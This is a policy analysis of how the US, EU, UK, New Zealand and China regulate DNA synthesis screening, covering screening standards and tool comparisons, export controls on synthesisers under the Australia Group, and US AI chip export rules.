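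Two bills would instead tie the screening duty to the sale. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced one of them, S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, as co-sponsor. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and order a review of the government's existing powers over biological risks. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, adds that the bill covers every provider selling to American customers and provides for audits and adversarial tests.

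The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that it was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill's stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce".

A law of this kind would affect private laboratories mainly by requiring their suppliers to check orders. Today a start-up can look for a supplier that screens orders, or for one that asks fewer questions if it wants to avoid the paperwork. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and extend the screening duty to resellers and makers of synthesis machines, including for sales to foreign customers. NTI's proposal would give Commerce one year to issue binding rules and require it to review them every two years.

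The bills compete for attention with several others, including one that would have NIST develop technical standards and another that would restrict federal agencies to verified providers. Any that have not passed when the session of Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. If that happened and Commerce took its full year, binding rules for private buyers would arrive in early 2028 at the soonest. A statute would last longer than NSTM-6, which a later president can revise without Congress.

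### The European, British, New Zealand and Chinese approaches

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, mainly to help biotechnology companies grow in Europe, but the Act also includes biosecurity duties. Companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU would have to check orders for sequences of concern and establish that the customer has a legitimate use. The Act would also control benchtop synthesisers. As a regulation, it would apply in all 27 member states without separate national laws. Before it becomes law, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on a text, and either can change the biosecurity duties.

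If the reported ceiling on fines remains, a company with €20 million in yearly revenue could be fined up to €1 million. The European fines would put pressure on the seller, whereas the American policy puts most of it on the customer. The European approach suits a market with many private buyers. The American approach is quicker to introduce, because a government can usually change its funding conditions without a new law, and it gives every funded university a reason to ask whether its supplier screens.

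In its October 2024 guidance, the British government asks DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers, and asks customers to buy from companies that do so. Companies can ignore the guidance without committing an offence, but it gives careful companies a common reference and would give a future law a starting point. The British cost-benefit study supports such a law. Its estimates are for mandatory screening, so they are little help in judging how much the guidance achieves.

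Putting screening into a larger bill can delay it for unrelated political reasons, as happened in New Zealand. The country's Gene Technology Bill, introduced in December 2024, would replace its restrictive rules on genetic modification and create a new regulator. Genetically modified crops and animals have been contentious there for decades, and disagreement over the wider reform stalled the bill, including its screening duty. The European duties could be delayed in the same way, since Parliament and the Council could spend a long time on parts of the Biotech Act unrelated to DNA orders.

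Chinese law focuses on the buyer. Article 39 of the Biosecurity Law requires anyone who buys or imports equipment or "special biological agents" on a control list to register the purchase, make sure it is traceable and file it with the government. Individuals may not buy or hold listed items at all. Another article allows only organisations legally established in China to do medium- and high-risk biotechnology research, and they must obtain approval or file a notice. These duties are broader than the American policy because they apply whether the money is public or private, but narrower because they depend on the list. Article 39 doesn't specify how a DNA company should compare an order with known threats, how short a sequence it should check or what it should do after a match. Providers that belong to the international industry consortium follow its protocol on those points, but this is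 a condition of membership, not a requirement of Article 39.

### One order under three sets of rules

A university laboratory developing a test for a cattle disease might need a 300-nucleotide piece of a gene from the virus to confirm that the test works. The virus is on the government's list of controlled pathogens, but the piece can't infect anything, and laboratories order such material routinely.

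Suppose first that the laboratory is American, has a federal grant and places the order after October 2027. It must order from a company on the government's list. The company sends the sequence to a Screener, which finds the match, and the company confirms that the laboratory is genuine. The Screener reports the flagged order to the federal authorities. The order and the company's correspondence with the laboratory stay on file until at least 2035. If the laboratory had used an unlisted supplier, the university could have lost funding, even though the material was harmless.

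A nearby start-up funded entirely by investors could order the same piece from the unlisted supplier without breaking the policy. The supplier might still check the order, but the start-up's funding creates no duty to do so.

Under the European Commission's proposal, the supplier would have to check the sequence and the customer whether the order came from the university or the start-up. The supplier, not the customer, would face a fine for failing to do so. Until the proposal becomes law, EU rules leave it to the supplier whether to check either customer's order.

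A British supplier that follows its government's guidance would take much the same steps as the American one, up to deciding whether to ship. But if it doesn't follow the guidance, neither it nor the customer faces a penalty. No government agency has tested its software against a national standard, either. To sell to the American university, however, the supplier would have to meet the American conditions. A company with customers in all three places might apply the strictest procedure to every order, although it would still have to send its reports to different authorities.

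### Cost, delay and the advantage to large firms

The open letter of June 2026 asked Congress for the broader kind of rule, which would cover all orders and require companies to keep records. Its signatories included life scientists, national security specialists, former White House officials and the heads of AI companies, and GEN describes screening as a rare point of consensus among them. Hopkins attributes the momentum in Washington to security concerns in both parties, recent biosecurity incidents and an industry that wants the requirements written into law. The objections are mostly about how a mandate would work in practice.

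Cost is the oldest of these difficulties. Gronvall explained in an interview with KPBS (2019) that genes keep getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a near match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. Lowering the screening threshold to 50 nucleotides makes this worse, since short pieces sell for less. In IFP's example, human review costs $14.04 per customer, which would add 20% to a single $70 order and double the price of a $14 one. A customer who orders ten times a year needs far less checking per order, so the burden is greatest for companies with many occasional buyers.

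In 2019, Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, so that screening would become a commercial advantage. NSTM-6 now imposes this requirement, which helps companies that depend on universities, but they still compete for private customers with rivals that don't pay for screening. NTI says that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the entire market. Cheaper checks would also help. In IFP's example, AI-assisted review cost less than a tenth as much as human review.

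Major companies' support for a mandate can also be a reason for suspicion. They already have screening staff and can spread the cost over many orders, so a mandate may hurt their small competitors more. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks for American policy. NSTM-6 reduces the problem by letting companies use an outside Screener, but much will depend on what verified Screeners charge. Under the 2024 framework, providers could choose commercial, open-source or in-house software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The objection that a mandate favors large firms becomes much stronger if only expensive systems pass NIST's tests. If a free one passes, a small company's main remaining expense will be checking its customers.

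The third objection is that regulation is too slow for the technology. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that formal rules take a long time to write and are hard to change, and it preferred voluntary guidelines backed by government policy. The US government's delays since then support the complaint about speed. Its new policy came 15 months late, and it had not issued guidance on the test of function by the deadline. But it missed both dates while using executive policy, which is more flexible than legislation, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee speed.

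For years, screening guidance was voluntary, so companies could ignore it. A law could require screening and leave the technical details to an agency that updates them, roughly as S. 3741 proposes with Commerce and NIST. The agency would still need an assured budget for this work, which NSTM-6 lacks.

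## Can shared standards and screening tools bring national rules together?

Several countries' laws could leave the technical details of screening to the same outside standard rather than to national agencies. If American, European and British rules all referred to one definition of a sequence of concern, a provider selling in all three markets could use a single screening procedure, and the governments wouldn't need a treaty.

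A technical standard becomes an international rule in stages. Experts from companies, governments and universities agree on a text. Laws then refer to it, or large buyers require suppliers to meet it, and independent auditors certify the companies that do. Many manufacturers, for example, buy only from suppliers certified to ISO 9001, a quality management standard, whichever country the supplier is in.

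Experts have written standards for DNA screening, but governments have mostly drawn up their own rules instead, and certification has only just begun. Beal and Alexanian (2025) point out in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that careful companies therefore pay for checks that their rivals can simply claim to make. Governments also hesitate to penalise a company when there is no agreement on what its screening should have caught.

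| | What it provides | Who uses it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Rules on sequences, customers, records, refusals and legal compliance | Member companies, 34 in 2025 | Mostly the members themselves |
| ISO 20688-2 | A quality standard for synthetic DNA with one clause on biosafety and biosecurity | Companies that choose to follow it | No established certification of screening |
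| Common Mechanism | Free screening software | Companies that choose to install it | The company using it |
| SecureDNA | Screening software that keeps orders and hazard lists private | Companies that choose to connect to it | The company using it |
| Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium | A definition of sequences of concern, with about 1.1 million test sequences | About two dozen participating organisations | Members review each other's changes |
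| NIST test set | Sequences for testing basic software performance | Companies that volunteer for a test | IBBIS and SecureDNA, which issue a pass or fail |

### The protocol, the ISO standard and the software

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) wrote the oldest of these texts. According to EBRC, Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the consortium in 2009. Members compare orders with a shared database of regulated pathogens, which combines the Australia Group's control lists with two American lists and the EU's list of dual-use goods. Members in different countries therefore screen against the same set of organisms, which is already a modest form of harmonisation.

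The 2024 version of the protocol is less precise about what counts as a sequence of concern. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which extends to "any sequence that can be misused to cause significant harm". Two conscientious companies could apply that to quite different genes. The influenza test described earlier also showed that a common protocol does not guarantee good performance.

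ISO 20688-2 has a broader mandate than an industry group's protocol because ISO's members are national standards bodies. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders, though countries don't have to adopt it. Screening is a small part of the standard, which also covers quality management, resources, production and the specifications of the delivered product (ISO, 2024). The final draft's contents list has a single sub-clause on a "DNA sequence screening mechanism" (ISO, 2024). A company could meet such a general requirement in many ways.

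The ISO (2026) work programme includes a more detailed text, Part 3, with implementation guidance on sequence screening and related security measures. On 17 June 2026, Part 3 was at the preliminary stage, the earliest in ISO's process. ISO standards commonly take about three years from proposal to publication, so Part 3 may well be published after the American purchasing rule is in full force.

Shared software can align companies' screening faster than written rules can, since two companies that run the same version on the same order should get the same result. This was part of the reason for the Common Mechanism, which NTI and the World Economic Forum started and IBBIS now runs. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues describe it in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The program looks for sequences of concern, checks whether an order's closest match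 is a regulated pathogen, and clears genes known to be harmless. Its developers wanted to spare small companies the cost of building their own system. According to Zakaria and colleagues, they also based it in Switzerland so that no company would see it as one government's tool.

SecureDNA, a foundation in Basel, provides software that converts an order into scrambled codes on the DNA synthesis company's own computer and compares them with a remote database. The company can screen the order without disclosing its customer's design, and SecureDNA doesn't have to hand over its list of hazards.

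Neither program decides whether to ship, so two companies with identical software may make opposite decisions about the same flagged customer.

### Resemblance or function?

The hardest technical disagreement is over what screening software should look for. Most screening checks for resemblance to listed pathogens and toxins. This is the easier approach to harmonise because governments already have the lists and can copy one another's.

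It is also a crude guide to danger. Participants in the workshops for EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) noted that many sequences unique to regulated organisms are harmless, while some hazardous ones come from organisms that are not on any list. Most genes in the bacterium that causes anthrax, for example, have little to do with the disease.

The alternative is to screen sequences by their function, which the 2024 American framework was due to add. Someone then has to decide which functions are dangerous, and the functions of many genes are unknown. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, warns of "regulatory paralysis" if governments lack a definition they can apply in practice.

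Companies have long asked for a detailed official database of controlled genetic elements. In 2006 an American advisory board recommended that the US government clarify which genetic elements its export controls cover. Beal and Alexanian wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no effort in the United States, Britain or the EU to build such a database. France took a partial step in 2023 when it named specific bacterial genes that require a licence. In the United States, NIST is now responsible for this work but has yet to do it.

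The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) is trying to settle the question without waiting for governments. It grew out of an IGSC working group and includes DNA companies, software developers, officials and scientists. Any member can propose a rule, such as one that clears the genes for ribosomal RNA, which every cell uses to make proteins. A proposal about risk must cite scientific literature, and members discuss it until no serious technical objection remains.

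The consortium's most useful idea is to say openly where experts disagree. Beal and Alexanian, who lead it, propose leaving disputed sequences out of compliance tests. A company could then fail for missing something that everyone considers dangerous, but not for making a reasonable judgement about an obscure gene. At present, a cautious company may lose customers and a permissive one may be penalised if officials later disagree with it, so both have good reason to oppose enforcement.

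Industry leadership of this work creates a conflict of interest, because companies save money whenever experts classify a sequence as harmless. Beal and Alexanian treat this incentive as an advantage, because security officials find it easier to restrict sequences than to clear them. The requirement for scientific evidence and the presence of officials and outside scientists limit the conflict. Still, members adopted 18 of their first 22 proposals unanimously, and the other four drew one dissenting vote each, over minor points. That may reflect thorough preparation, or members who already think alike. The consortium is recruiting experts from more countries, which would help with both the conflict of interest and any like-mindedness.

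### Why two compliant screeners can disagree

The best controlled comparison of tools comes from NIST. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) ran 999 sequences, each 200 nucleotides long, through six tools. About half came from genes that help regulated bacteria and viruses cause disease, and the rest came from organisms not known to be harmful. The developers who ran the test themselves did not know which sequences were which.

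Each of the six tools found at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of all 999 sequences correctly. All six matched NIST's classification on 923 sequences, and a majority vote would have classified all 999 correctly. But NIST had deliberately chosen clear cases, so the test shows that the tools share a baseline and gives little evidence of how they handle difficult orders.

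Even these clear cases produced disagreements. The American exemption for sequences shared with unregulated organisms didn't specify whether the match had to be in the DNA or in the protein, and some sequences were unique by one measure but common by the other. The guidance also didn't define "housekeeping" genes, which keep a cell running. One tool cleared a gene as housekeeping, but NIST had labelled it dangerous because a public database linked it to disease. Other differences came from the reference databases, which don't contain the same organisms and sometimes classify the same organism differently.

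In each case both screeners could claim to have followed the guidance. The underlying problem, which Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues had identified in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024), is that official rules leave most technical decisions to whoever implements them. So two governments could adopt the same text and still get different verdicts on the same order.

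The SBRC's comparison is much larger and includes the difficult cases. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues ran about 1.1 million sequences through four tools for *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026). They report agreement on 80.5% of the sequences and outright dispute on 4.4%, and say the rest are too poorly understood to classify.

The 80.5% figure overstates how much the tools agree. Much of the collection comes from harmless relatives of dangerous organisms, and the tools nearly always cleared those sequences. Among sequences from the regulated pathogens and toxins, agreement fell to 52.8% and conflicting results rose to 8.5%. The researchers also counted the tools as agreeing that a sequence was dangerous if one flagged it and none cleared it, even if the other three gave inconclusive results. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that tools can agree and still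 be wrong.

| | NIST comparison | SBRC comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 6 | 4 |
| Sequences | 999 clear cases | About 1.1 million, including difficult cases |
| Length | 200 nucleotides | 200 to 10,000 nucleotides |
| Agreement | 92% (all tools agree with NIST) | 80.5% overall, 52.8% for regulated pathogens and toxins |

Discussion reduces the disputes. Over 11 months the consortium wrote rules for viruses that could cause human pandemics, for controlled toxins and for several classes of harmless gene. The number of disputed sequences from controlled viruses fell by 44.3%. Members decided, for example, that software should flag one virus because it is related to a known dangerous one, and that it should ignore a regulatory gene from a listed bacterium. The developers then changed their tools to match, and no government had to amend a law.

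Progress was much slower across the whole collection, where disputes fell by 10.7%, from roughly 48,000 sequences to 43,000. The priorities for 2026 include bacteria and fungi, which have far more genes than viruses. Another priority is deciding how to handle a sequence that countries regulate differently even though the risk is the same, a question science can't settle.

Neither comparison covers orders of 50 to 199 nucleotides, which the new American policy includes. Agreement on sequences this short could well be lower. A government that wanted to recognise American checks, or have its own recognised in return, would need a separate test of these orders.

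### Sequences that AI designs

Kato and colleagues explain that screening by resemblance assumes a dangerous sequence will look like one already in a database. AI design tools weaken that assumption because they can propose a protein that should do the same job as a natural one but has a substantially different sequence. This helps in medicine, where a redesigned protein may be more stable or easier to make, but screeners could fail to recognize a new version of a known toxin.

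In 2025 Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Science* that such redesigned proteins could escape existing screening software. Major providers updated their screening in response, according to Zakaria and colleagues, but a later study by an overlapping group found that the updated tools still varied in performance. It is encouraging that companies acted without waiting for legislation. A gap between countries remains, however, because a provider that never installs the update may still comply fully with a national rule based only on resemblance to listed organisms.

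Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, want screening to predict function directly. Proteins have to fold and bind in particular ways to work, so harmful ones should share features that software can learn even when their sequences differ. Current methods cannot predict everything a protein might do, but a screener needs to answer a much narrower question, such as whether it can confidently rule out a particular kind of toxin. Abel and colleagues would start with well-known toxins, move on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells, and leave more complicated functions for later.

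This is a research programme, and it would be hard to put into practice. If a company ran 100 specialised models, each of which wrongly flagged one harmless order in 1,000, staff would have to review almost 10% of harmless orders, assuming the models' mistakes were independent. Short sequences are also hard for these models to classify. The training data would include information about which changes leave a toxin working, so Abel and colleagues propose giving the data only to secure institutions, the finished models to trusted companies, and an online screening service to everyone else. Governments would then have to agree on which foreign companies to trust.

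### What stands in the way of mutual recognition

Mutual recognition depends on a certificate that governments can accept, and none yet covers a provider's whole screening process. Since October 2025, IBBIS and SecureDNA have each offered companies a blinded test of their sequence screening that uses NIST's sequences. A pass shows that a company has working basic screening software, but not what the company does after the software flags a sequence. Both organisations also develop screening software, so a government might reasonably want an examiner that doesn't.

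Beal and Alexanian set out a timetable for a fuller certificate, under which auditors would eventually place realistic test orders to check screening of the customer as well as the sequence. They expected the US government to require certification by the third quarter of 2026 and at least some other governments to follow by the end of the year. The US policy missed that date, and the EU, Britain and New Zealand ended the year without a mandate. The timetable also depended on somebody paying the certifiers. An outside commentary, also titled *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), supports the plan but finds that it gives little concrete detail on international harmonisation.

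Customer checks are further behind than sequence checks. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares the 2024 American framework, the British guidance, the IGSC protocol and the ISO standard. All four call for identity checks on every customer, and for evidence of legitimacy and intended use when someone orders a sequence of concern, but they differ on what counts as evidence. The British guidance and the IGSC protocol mention government-issued identity documents for such orders, while the American framework and the ISO standard don't. The ISO standard also omits government permits and export-control declarations.

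Even with agreement on the principle, the employee who handles the order has to use a great deal of judgment. Customers often describe their purpose only as "research purposes". A university email address is useful evidence in some countries, but legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts. IBBIS planned to ask established institutions for a biosafety officer's signature, then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Carter and colleagues conclude that the standards aren't yet mature enough for anyone to certify a provider's customer checks.

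One proposal is to start with a short list of warning signs that every responsible company would follow up, such as a customer who tries to stay anonymous or whose name matches one on the UN sanctions list. Countries would agree on what a provider must establish but accept different documents as proof. That seems achievable, and it would separate companies that check their customers from companies that don't. It wouldn't resolve ambiguous cases, where a provider in one country accepts a customer whom a provider in another would refuse.

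A transferable approval could help with customers who regularly order sequences of concern. SecureDNA is testing certificates that record a biosafety officer's approval for a named user to order particular sequences, so that the screening system can take it into account. For this to work across borders, providers would have to trust biosafety officers in other countries, and many institutions don't have a biosafety officer.

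Secrecy is a harder problem because governments and companies want to protect the information that would let governments check each other's screening. A detailed hazard list could help someone with bad intentions, and participants in EBRC's workshops disagreed about how widely to share one. They also couldn't agree on who should decide what goes into a common database or who should pay for it. The SBRC licenses its test sequences only to qualified organisations, which is a sensible precaution, but a regulator without a licence has to take the results on trust. SecureDNA's system compares sequences in scrambled form, which protects the hazard list and the customer's design during screening. An auditor would still need a way to confirm that the hidden list is complete.

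Companies are just as reluctant to share details of refused orders. An order may contain a customer's trade secrets, and a company that passes on a mistaken suspicion could be sued. Cooperation between competitors may also raise antitrust questions. Seltzer and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, propose a "safe harbour" network in which companies can share such information with legal protection. It is modelled on a system in which airlines pool safety data. The network would collect as little data as possible, look for suspicious patterns across companies and send out alerts. It could also identify sequences that companies classify differently, so that the SBRC would know where to concentrate.

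MITRE hosts the aviation system and would be a natural candidate to run the new one, so its staff have an interest in the proposal. Their argument is sound but incomplete. The network would need high participation, and a voluntary one would have to offer companies enough to outweigh the legal risk. An American safe harbour also couldn't protect a European company from a claim under European privacy law. As a simpler first step, Rose, Alexanian and colleagues recommend in *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) that each government name an office to receive reports of suspicious orders. The United States has one in the FBI, but RAND's interviewees described a lack of EU contacts, so it isn't clear whom the FBI would call to warn European companies about a refused buyer.

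## How do export-control groups handle synthesis machines and AI chips?

A government that refuses to license the export of a dangerous machine can warn the other members of its export-control group about the buyer, whereas DNA providers in different countries have no established way to warn each other. The Australia Group, the main export-control group for biological and chemical goods, added synthesis machines to its control list in 2017. No group has managed to list the chips used for advanced AI, so the United States wrote its own rules and then tried to persuade other governments to adopt similar ones, with mixed success.

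### How the Australia Group works

During the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, UN investigators looking into chemical weapons found that some of the ingredients and equipment had come from Western countries. In response, fifteen participants founded the Australia Group in 1985 (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). The group began covering biological weapons in 1991 and later added equipment, software and the risk of terrorism. It has no treaty, and Australia permanently chairs it and runs its small secretariat.

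A change to the list usually starts with a proposal, which officials and technical experts from the member governments discuss. Every participant has to accept the proposal. Between meetings, the group can use a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. The group then publishes the new list, and each government writes it into national law. A company that wants to export a listed item must then apply to its own government for a licence, and that government tells the other members if it refuses.

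Consensus produces matching lists, since no government has to adopt an entry it opposed, but it does much less to make governments' decisions match. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) list factors for governments to consider, such as the stated use, the buyer's record and the quality of export controls in the receiving country. They leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the government concerned, so two officials can check the same application against the same list and disagree about the buyer.

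The group's "no undercut" policy narrows this difference, but a member may still approve a sale that another member has refused, as long as it consults that member first.

Suppose a research institute asks a company in country A for a listed synthesiser, and A refuses the licence. The institute then orders a similar machine from a company in country B. B has to consult A before approving the sale. What B learns may lead it to refuse too, but it can still approve the sale. If the institute had gone to B first, B would have had no refusal to consult A about, so A's stricter view would not have affected the decision.

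The policy also does not cover refusals under "catch-all" powers, which let a government stop the export of an unlisted item that it suspects is for a weapons programme. Members are encouraged to share information about these refusals, but they have no duty to consult. This matters for synthesis machines because many are too limited to be on the list.

Governments also adopt the Australia Group's list at different speeds. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), adopted the group's 2023 and 2024 decisions together on 23 December 2024 (BIS, *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions*, 2024). They included a control on machines that make peptides, which are short chains of amino acids (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adopts New Chembio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule*, 2024). The European Commission, which copies the decisions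 of four export-control groups into a single EU list, did not adopt the Australia Group's 2024 decisions until September 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025). For about nine months, an exporter could therefore have needed a US licence for something the EU list did not yet cover, even though the governments had agreed on it.

### Which synthesis machines need a licence?

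WorldECR (2018) reports that the Australia Group agreed to add nucleic acid synthesisers to its control list at a meeting in 2017. The United States added them to its own list in April 2018. The Australia Group's original entry covered automated machines designed to make continuous strands of more than 1,500 nucleotides with an error rate below 5% in a single run. In 2021 members used the silence procedure to add software for these machines, and the United States adopted the change that October in BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2021).

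The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software*, dated 1 October 2025, makes the entry much broader by lowering the minimum DNA length to 0.5 kilobases and dropping the error-rate condition. Previously, a machine that made long but faulty DNA was not controlled, and exporters had to know a machine's error rate to be sure whether they needed a licence.

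This change will take time to reach national law. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, an article from the second half of 2025, still gives 1.5 kilobases as the threshold on both the American list and the group's. The new threshold therefore probably dates from 2025, which would make it too recent for the EU update that September. Until all members adopt it, a machine that makes strands of 1,000 nucleotides may need a licence in one member country and not in another.

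Many benchtop synthesisers fall below both thresholds. The Arms Control Association says newer machines, which use enzymes, make strands of up to 120 nucleotides, about a quarter of the new limit. Older chemical machines, sold since the 1980s, typically make even shorter strands. Larger systems that also join short strands into gene-length DNA are the most likely to need a licence.

The new American screening policy starts at 50 nucleotides, a tenth of the Australia Group's threshold. A benchtop machine that makes strands of 120 nucleotides would have to check its jobs if a federally funded American laboratory bought it, but the manufacturer could export the same model without the licence that a listed machine needs. The two thresholds don't have to be equal, because checking a job takes software a moment and rarely stops legitimate work, whereas a licence application can delay a whole laboratory.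 If the group lowered its threshold to 50, governments would have to process applications for a type of machine that has been common for decades.

An export licence also checks the buyer only once, and doesn't control what the machine makes in the following ten years. The guidelines ask governments to seek assurances about re-export, but the Arms Control Association considers resale a continuing weakness and wants sellers to report every transfer to a government agency. It also cites an IFP report in which manufacturers admitted to breaking export rules unwittingly. Hopkins criticises export controls more generally for having historically relied on lists of products rather than an assessment of risk in the synthesis process. DNA companies may therefore have to follow two sets of rules that don't fit together.

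### Who is outside the group?

The group has 42 member countries and the EU. They include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, all the EU states and, since 2018, India. China and Russia are not members.

The most important non-member is China, which has more makers of gene-length DNA than any other country. A Chinese manufacturer of synthesis machines needs permission only from Beijing, which has its own export list for biological goods. If a member refuses a buyer who then turns to a Chinese company, the no-undercut policy does not require Beijing to consult anyone, and members do not have to consult Beijing about its refusals.

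The Australia Group (2026) noted at its June 2026 meeting that many non-members use its control list in their own laws. Albania and Montenegro formally pledged to follow the group's rules in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Singapore, an important trading hub, attended a session for outsiders at the 2025 meeting. But a country can copy the public list without joining the confidential exchange of refusals, and it is the exchange that would stop a buyer from trying one government after another.

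Admitting China to the Australia Group would close the biggest gap but might also leave the group unable to agree on changes. Brockmann observes that it has been the most consistent of the export-control groups at agreeing on changes to its lists, and that its members are relatively like-minded. But China has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, in which developing countries criticise these groups. Because the Australia Group decides by consensus, it can't easily include a government that doubts its legitimacy. Brockmann finds that even with like-minded members, the group has had no major reform in ten years.

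### Why chips took a different route

AI chips would normally fall under another group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Both groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a new entry, but only the Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia. Brockmann describes all the export-control groups that Russia belongs to as increasingly bogged down since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Still, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the control lists that year.

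Russia's veto is only part of the explanation. Wassenaar's founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states, and the American chip rules of October 2022 were aimed mainly at China. Even without Russia, Washington would have had to persuade some 40 governments to restrict exports to China specifically, and several of them have companies that earn a lot of money there.

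The United States could restrict AI chip exports almost alone, because American companies design most of the advanced AI chips that countries import, and US law claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Chipmaking equipment was harder to restrict alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. If American manufacturers alone had stopped selling to China, their foreign competitors could have taken much of the business.

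In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on exports of chipmaking equipment. The three governments did not publish the terms, and each carried them out under its own law. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for more of ASML's machines that September. Neither rule names China. Negotiating among three countries was faster than negotiating in a group of 42, and it brought in the two foreign governments whose companies mattered most. But there is no public common list for other countries to copy, and any of the three can change its policy without a formal procedure.

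BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) later extended American authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that had suitable controls of their own. This put pressure on governments to match the American rule or have Washington regulate their companies' exports directly.

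Some governments now coordinate new controls outside the established groups. In July 2026 New Zealand added national controls on certain materials and electronics alongside "like-minded countries", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Update to the New Zealand Strategic Goods List, July 2026* (2026). Members of the established groups can't veto controls made this way, but each government can choose which controls to copy and when.

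### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control advanced chip exports worldwide through a single regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could import the chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained largely shut out. Most countries were in the middle tier, where a typical country had a quota equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027 and could get more if its data centres met American security conditions.

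This attempt at harmonisation offered better access to chips to any country or company that adopted the security measures. It also covered the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most advanced AI models.

The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies. BIS formally rescinded most of it only on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear during those 18 months which provisions still applied.

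The administration preferred to negotiate country by country. In November 2025, for example, it authorised one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Such deals can be tailored to each buyer, but they give other governments no general standard to meet.

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. The declaration is not legally binding, and the coalition has no common control list like the Australia Group's.

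Joining the coalition doesn't guarantee access to chips either. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for buyers to divert chips to China. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that about 40 countries already needed licences, as did Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the Emirates need a licence unless they involve only pre-approved companies, and that Israeli chip designers can't get the "authorized" status open to designers in some other countries. Three members of the coalition therefore face tighter rules than many countries that never joined.

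Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, in the five newly listed countries, the rule exempts recipients headquartered in the United States from needing a licence but requires them to report every month. A Malaysian data-centre company may have to wait for approval while an American competitor in Malaysia receives the same chips without it. BIS may find American companies easier to hold to account, but the exemption gives the Malaysian government a reason to resent the control it is supposed to help enforce.

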